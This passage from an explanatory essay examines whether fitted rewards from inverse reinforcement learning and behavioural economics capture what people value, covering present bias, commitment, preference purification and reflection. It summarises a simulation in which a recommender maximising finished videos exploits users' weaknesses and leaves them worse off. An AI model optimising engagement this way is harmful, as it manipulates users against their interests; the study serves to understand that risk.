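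Without the forecasts, we could explain the expensive contract equally well by assuming a sophisticated discounter. Suppose a visit takes $15 worth of effort now and brings $35 worth of health later, with β = 0.6 and δ = 1. On the day, the health benefit feels like $21, so the person will go if the gym charges nothing at the door but not if it charges $10. A month ahead, the visit seems worth $35 − $15 = $20, so this person would rather pay $17 a visit through a monthly contract than pay per visit and never go. But members predicted more than twice as many visits as they made, which someone who understood their own habits this well would not have done.

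Cancellations support the same conclusion. Monthly members paid extra to be able to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year. Those who did cancel let an average of 2.31 full months pass between their last visit and cancelling, at a cost of $160 to $200 at standard prices. A naive member who always means to cancel next week would behave like this.

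A forgetful member would do the same. DellaVigna and Malmendier list eight findings and compare them with several explanations, including forgetfulness, a dislike of paying per visit and pressure from sales staff. Only two of their explanations fit all eight: naive present bias, and members overestimating how efficient they will be, for example by expecting future visits to take less effort than they do. Members who overestimate their efficiency have a mistaken forecast but no self-control problem. The difficulty is similar to that of noisy forecasts that look like discounting, except that here the forecast is too optimistic.

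### Choosing to have fewer choices

What people will pay to restrict their own future choices can provide further evidence. For instance, the women in the mammogram example could book next year's appointment now and agree to a large penalty for missing it. Combined with stated expectations, this separates most of the possibilities:

| Kind of person | Forecast of own behaviour | Pays for a restriction |
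|---|---|---|
| Not present-biased | Accurate | No |
| Present-biased and sophisticated | Accurate | Yes |
| Present-biased and naive | Too optimistic | No |
| Not present-biased, but underestimates the effort | Too optimistic | No |

The sophisticated woman would give up as much as 1.8 units to have the penalty in place, because it gets her to have a mammogram she would otherwise never have. The naive woman would give up nothing, since she expects to go anyway. Low demand for commitment is therefore weak evidence that people aren't present-biased.

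The last two rows of the table are the same, and they represent the two explanations that the gym data didn't rule out. Showing members their attendance records might distinguish between these explanations. A naive member who took the record seriously would have a reason to want a commitment, while one who had underestimated the effort could just switch to paying per visit.

Commitment choices matter because present bias is not the only possible explanation for broken plans. Abbring and colleagues call preference reversals the defining feature of present bias, but they point out that utilities that change over time could also produce them. In an example from the economist Richard Thaler, someone prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but would wait the extra day for the second apple if the choice were a year away. That person might simply be hungry today.

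*Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) offers another possibility, that people's discount rates vary at random. Suppose someone's weight on the following week's rewards is either 0.5 or 1, with equal chances each week. The average weight is 0.75, so ahead of time the person values 15 units a week later at 11.25 and plans to wait for them instead of taking 10. When the week comes, the weight is 0.5 half the time, and the person then takes the 10.

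This person has no reason to pay for a commitment. Leaving the choice open gives them 10 in an impatient week and 15 in a patient one, an average of 12.5, while committing to wait gives them 11.25. The quasi-hyperbolic discounter in the earlier example breaks the same plan, but would pay to prevent this if they were sophisticated, meaning that they foresaw their own bias.

Abbring and colleagues suggest that researchers should base their estimates on this kind of evidence instead of on exclusion restrictions alone. As far as they knew, nobody had yet done so formally in a dynamic discrete choice model.

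### What the field studies add and still assume

The gym data include a price list, which shows how many dollars each contract would save at each level of attendance, and members' forecasts, which show that many mispredicted their own behavior when they chose a contract. The restaurant map had no contracts, prices or forecasts of where people would eat. Its closest equivalent to a commitment choice was Beth's detour, and the observer had to guess why she took it.

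But analysts still have to decide what people's utility can depend on. DellaVigna and Malmendier assume that exercise has immediate costs and delayed benefits, which seems right for most people but not for someone who goes to the gym to see friends. In the margarine study, Abbring and colleagues fix the utility of buying some other spread at zero, and as in the drawbridge example, that choice can affect the model's predictions when circumstances change. An estimate of β also doesn't settle which self's preferences should count.

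The models also require an assumption about what people expect. To infer β and δ, Abbring and colleagues assume that shoppers know how likely prices are to change and correctly predict their own future purchases. The gym members predicted they would exercise more than twice as often as they did, even though they had every opportunity to learn how often they exercised.

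## Whether a fitted reward is what a person values

Suppose an observer had solved every problem so far. The observer's model of Bob, the long-term smoker, includes his real options and beliefs, and its fitted reward predicts what he will do in any circumstances. The last of the five premises, that this reward is what Bob values, could still be false.

Steinhardt and Evans argue that standard IRL would fail to infer Bob's true values even from an infinite series of randomly varied situations, because the theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well in so many of them. When people conclude that he is addicted and doesn't value smoking, they rely on their experience of addiction and of what people tend to care about, which is hard to write down as formal assumptions. Steinhardt and Evans add that an assistant that didn't promote Bob's habit would not be paternalistic, since it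 wouldn't be imposing anyone else's values on him. But this is true only if Bob really doesn't value smoking, which we can't establish from his behaviour.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulate the gap between predicting people and serving them. A recommender picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Five features of each video concern what users enjoy, such as the storyline, and five concern tricks that keep them watching, such as cliffhangers. The user watches a video to the end with probability

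exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. Watching is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to the user, compared with 0 for doing something else. Two invented videos show how the goals come apart:

| | Δ_R² | Δ_p² | Chance that the user finishes it | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
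| Close to the user's tastes, few effective tricks | 0.05 | 0.70 | 47% | 5 |
| Further from the user's tastes, effective tricks | 0.12 | 0.12 | 79% | −2 |

A recommender that has full information about the user and maximises finished videos picks the second. In the simulation, users finished about 77% of the videos from such a recommender, with an average value to them of about −2.4. When the recommender chose videos based only on users' preferences, they finished about 46%, with an average value of about 3.

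The two distances play the same role in the formula for watching. If the researchers had called the cliffhangers a preference and the storyline a trick, the viewing records would have been the same, but the best video for the user would have been different. The simulation shows how much harm a wrong label can do, but the researchers chose the labels themselves.

### Rewards without the delay

Evans and colleagues rank the restaurants by total utility before discounting, so they in effect treat the utilities as what the walker values and the discount rate k as a flaw.

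This standard is reasonable partly because it matches the walker's own view when both rewards are far enough away. As the rewards recede, their delays matter less to the comparison, so a hyperbolic discounter's ranking approaches the ranking by undiscounted totals. The standard also doesn't depend on when the observer asks. Some people even accept an inconvenience, as Beth does with her detour, to make sure they act on their earlier view.

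But it isn't obvious why the self that plans should overrule the self that eats the donut. The planner's view lasts longer, but the eater gets the pleasure. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), the economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden describe a man called Joe who buys cake in a cafeteria and later regrets it. They point out that if he hadn't brought enough money for cake, he might instead have regretted having to eat the cheaper fruit. He may also think that resolutions are good but that life should leave some room for spontaneity.

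A person may not have a single planning self, either. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), a longer paper by the same economists, describes an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, even with the same delivery time. Everyone was planning about a week ahead, so discounting doesn't explain the difference. An observer who trusts plans over impulses would still have to decide whether to trust the plans made after lunch or those made in the late afternoon.

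Removing all discounting can contradict the preferences even of a person who never changes their mind. If someone discounts exponentially, with δ = 0.9 per period, 15 units in five periods are worth 8.9 to them now, so they would rather have 10 now. They would make the same choice however far ahead they were asked. Without discounting, the 15 units would count as better, although this person never prefers them. One could instead remove only the present bias, β, and keep δ, but that requires deciding that present bias is a flaw and exponential discounting is a preference.

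### Judging welfare by choices alone

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a welfare criterion that favors neither of the two selves. Roughly, x is better for someone than y if they never choose y when x is available. Under weak assumptions, these comparisons never form a cycle, and no other criterion can rank more options without overruling some of the person's choices. Bernheim describes the approach as defining welfare directly by choice, without reference to well-being or underlying objectives. An observer who used it wouldn't need to infer a reward.

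The criterion is more cautious than the restaurant model's standard. Suppose donuts are worth 6, k is 1, and the walker can commit to a restaurant from any distance but makes the last choice at the fork. The two standards then give these verdicts:

| Value of the cafe | Better by undiscounted total | Better by Bernheim and Rangel's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 6 | Donuts | Donuts |
| Between 6 and 15 | Cafe | No verdict |
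| More than 15 | Cafe | Cafe |

In the middle row, the walker chooses the cafe from far away but donuts at the fork. Temptation reverses the choice only in this range, so the criterion doesn't determine which option the walker values in the cases where an assistant most needs to know.

According to Infante and colleagues, Bernheim and Rangel suggest narrowing the gap by leaving out "suspect" choices, which are those made in conditions that impair someone's ability to pay attention, process information or do what they want. Leaving out the choice at the fork would settle the middle row in favour of the cafe. But to show that the fork stops the walker from doing what they want, the observer must already know what the walker wants.

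Bob, who denies the health effects of smoking, is a harder case. If he smokes whenever he can, the basic criterion implies that smoking is better for him. His denial might be a reason to discount those choices, but if he has always been in denial, there would be no other choices from which to judge what is better for him.

### A rational agent inside the person

Economists call the attempt to remove errors from people's choices *preference purification*. The restaurant model does something very similar. It fits preferences along with a bias, then reads off the preferences as if the bias weren't there. Infante and colleagues discuss a medical version by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker, in which a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. The doctor fits a model in which the patient weights probabilities unevenly and dislikes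 losses more than they like equal gains, then sets both features to the values that expected utility theory requires.

Infante and colleagues object to an assumption behind this approach. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Economists purify preferences when choices depend on something with little apparent relevance to a person's interests, such as whether cake or fruit is at the front of a counter.
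2. The goal is to find the person's *latent preferences*, which are what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.
3. Latent preferences are supposed to be the person's own judgements about what is good for them, not an outside measure such as health or wealth.
4. They must also be the same in every context, since otherwise they couldn't settle which of the inconsistent choices was right.
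5. The person must therefore have some capacity for error-free reasoning that produces a single ranking whatever the context.

Infante and colleagues call this capacity the *inner rational agent*, and describe ordinary human psychology on this view as a shell around the agent that distorts what it wants. They think economists' method works as if people were like this, though they don't think economists literally believe it. They object that nobody has described how the agent's reasoning would work, and that psychologists can explain why people's choices vary with context without assuming such reasoning.

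They also question whether perfect reasoning would produce a single ranking. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits on attention, information, cognitive ability or self-control. Joe takes the cake or the fruit, depending on which is more prominent. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no correct formula for weighing one against the other. If there isn't, SuperReasoner makes no mistake by taking whichever is in front.

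An inconsistency in how people value something doesn't prove that they have one true value for it. In one experiment, the median value of a coffee mug was $7.12 for students who had been given one and could sell it, but $3.12 for students who were choosing between a mug and money. The difference seems irrational, but it isn't clear whether the first value is too high or the second too low.

The restaurant model has the same difficulty. Correcting the naive walker's false forecast produces a sophisticated walker, who still prefers donuts at the fork. Moving from that walker's preferences to undiscounted utility takes a further step. We can't justify that step as correcting a false belief about the shops, the delays or the walker's own future choices, because the sophisticated walker has no such false beliefs.

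### Cases where purification seems right

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify a mistake without assuming an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health in general and deeply regrets his sugar binges, it seems fair to conclude that he would be better off with fruit. Infante and colleagues respond that Joe might also value small pleasures and spontaneity, and that his view of their importance might depend on where he is. This is a good response if Joe is evenly torn, but it is less convincing if he says the same thing about cake almost everywhere except at the counter.

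Infante and colleagues accept that when energy companies sell an identical product at different prices, it is reasonable to say that a customer who pays more than necessary has made a mistake. They also allow that it may be reasonable to model a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit as having two systems in conflict. The daily smoker who keeps trying to quit is therefore one of the better candidates for purification, while Bob is a weaker one because he might not accept even an effective treatment.

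Another way to avoid the inner agent is to define purified preferences as those Joe would have if he were consistent but otherwise as similar as possible to the real Joe. This doesn't require any hidden reasoning in Joe's head, but it may not give a unique answer. Joe prefers cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is in front. Changing either preference would make him consistent, and neither change is obviously smaller.

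### Deciding what counts as a bias

Gorman and Armstrong define irrationality as any departure of the planner from a perfectly rational one. This covers a lot, because the word "bias" can refer to quite different parts of a model:

| What people might call a bias | What it is in the model |
|---|---|
| Working out only some of an action's consequences | A change to how the planner predicts outcomes |
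| Weakness of will | A change to the weights on short-term and long-term rewards |
| A cue that makes one feature of an option stand out | A change to how much that feature counts in one decision |
| A prejudice that someone would rather not have | A preference like any other |
| Recommendations that make someone's views more extreme | A process that changes preferences over time |

A reward function can represent a prejudice in the same way as a taste for noodles. Suppose someone would value a cafe at 14 but avoids it because they dislike the owner's accent. A researcher could give the accent a reward of −10, or could keep the cafe's value at 14 and assume the person underestimates it by 10 when planning. Both models predict the same choices about where to eat, but an assistant using the second would recommend the cafe much more strongly.

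An observer could ask whether the person wants to be rid of the dislike. The answer is useful evidence, but it is another preference, and the observer has to decide that it should take priority. The same is true of Joe's resolutions. If the observer ranks them above spontaneity, Joe's spontaneity counts as a bias, even though he endorses it.

Evidence of regret, false beliefs and attempts to quit bears on whether a fitted reward is what a person values, so the decision isn't arbitrary. But behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward, so an observer also needs normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong's examples include a person's wish to be free of unconscious prejudices and fears, and the assumption that moral values matter more than tastes. They think a complete list would be too complex to write by hand.

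### The reasons behind a preference

Even an observer who correctly separated bias from preference would have only a number for each option and would not know why the person cares about it. Tan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so an observer who knows only the preferences may not be able to extend them to new options in ways the person would endorse. Beth may value the Vegetarian Cafe at 14 because she cares about her health or because she cares about animals. Which reason she has matters if the cafe starts frying everything, or if a steakhouse opens with an excellent salad bar.

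Concepts such as health, beauty and humour are called "thick" because each both describes something and evaluates it. "Preferred" is thin, since it only ranks one option above another. Many thick concepts are also hard to reduce to a list of observable features. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made it easier.

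Tan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, then tries to weigh the values against one another, and finally acts on whatever ranking results. The second stage can fail. In one of their examples, a person can stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person might think that neither option is better and also that they are not equally good, which Tan and colleagues call a *preferential gap*.

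A scalar reward can't represent such a gap. Suppose the person picks each country half the time when asked on different occasions. A softmax model with α = 1 infers that the two are equally good. If the second country then offers a moving allowance worth 0.5, the model predicts that the person will pick it 62% of the time. But someone who can't weigh freedom against security may be just as undecided as before, even though they would like the money. An assistant that used the model might push them towards emigrating before they had formed a preference.

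One objection is that incomplete preferences are irrational because they leave people open to exploitation. Someone with a preference gap between two options might swap the first for the second, then swap the second for a slightly worse version of the first. Drawing on work by Thornley and Petersen, Tan and colleagues answer that a person can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. The person can follow this rule without completing their preferences.

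### A single number for limited purposes

A scalar reward can still be useful. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions are valuable partly because they are compact. A list of someone's preferences between whole possible futures could express much more, but it would be enormous and give little guidance in a new situation. They also think that within a particular context, people are usually willing to trade their values off against one another, so a local utility function can represent what they want. People are probably willing to make such trade-offs when choosing lunch near the office, but may not be when choosing a country to live in.

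Infante and colleagues defend a similar use of tidy models, which they call *regularisation*. An economic model of unemployment might assign every job seeker one home, although some people have two and others have none. Researchers have to assign these people a home somehow, but they needn't claim to have discovered where they really live. Similarly, a doctor could use a consistent model of an unconscious patient's preferences without claiming that the patient's actual preferences were consistent.

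This defence doesn't extend to correcting people. Infante and colleagues say their objections don't apply to regularisation as long as nobody presents it as finding people's errors or helping them choose better. An assistant could reasonably use a fitted reward to book a lunch that someone will probably like, but it would need further evidence to cancel their donut order on the grounds that they really wanted the cafe.

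### What people would choose on reflection

That evidence could come from choices people make after careful thought. Steinhardt and Evans describe the idea that people's decisions tend to fit their values better when they put more effort into deciding, for example by thinking for longer, consulting experts or trying out the options first. If that is right, a program could learn values by predicting what people would choose after enough reflection.

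This would help rule out some of the explanations for Bob's smoking. Talking to a doctor might end his denial about the health effects, and a few months on the treatment might show him that he wouldn't relapse. If he still chose to smoke after both, the theory that he values smoking would be much more plausible. Without trying the treatment, he might think for a long time and still smoke because he saw no hope of stopping.

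Reflection can also depend on how people go about it. Savage once faced two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais:

| | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2,500,000 |

He preferred the safer gamble in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, which violates his own theory. He then imagined the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took, so he decided to ignore them. Both choices then came down to whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of winning $2,500,000. He found that he wouldn't, changed his second choice to the safer gamble and concluded that he had corrected an error.

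Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they doubt it was the only correct way to resolve the inconsistency. Savage trusted his reaction to the third version of the problem more than his reactions to the first two. Someone else might have kept the second choice and changed the first, which would have been just as consistent. A person who didn't accept Savage's theory might have seen no reason to change either choice.

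Asking people which of their reflective selves to trust may not help. An economist suggested to Infante and colleagues that Joe could choose the context that best represents his true self. They replied that his answer may depend on whether he is in the cafeteria or in front of the mirror when asked.

Reflective choice is also hard to use in practice. Most recorded behaviour involves little reflection, and Steinhardt and Evans say that turning the idea into a tractable and safe algorithm remains a challenge. The restaurant team's project addressed part of this problem by trying to predict considered judgements from signals that are easier to collect. But a program trained to do this still needs examples of considered judgements, and someone has to decide how much and what kind of thought is enough.

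Comparing several procedures may avoid the need to choose one. If a smoker wants to quit when asked before a cigarette, after one, after talking to a doctor and after a month without smoking, it matters little which answer an assistant relies on. But if Joe gives a different answer each time someone asks him about cake, an assistant has little reason to overrule what he chose at the counter.
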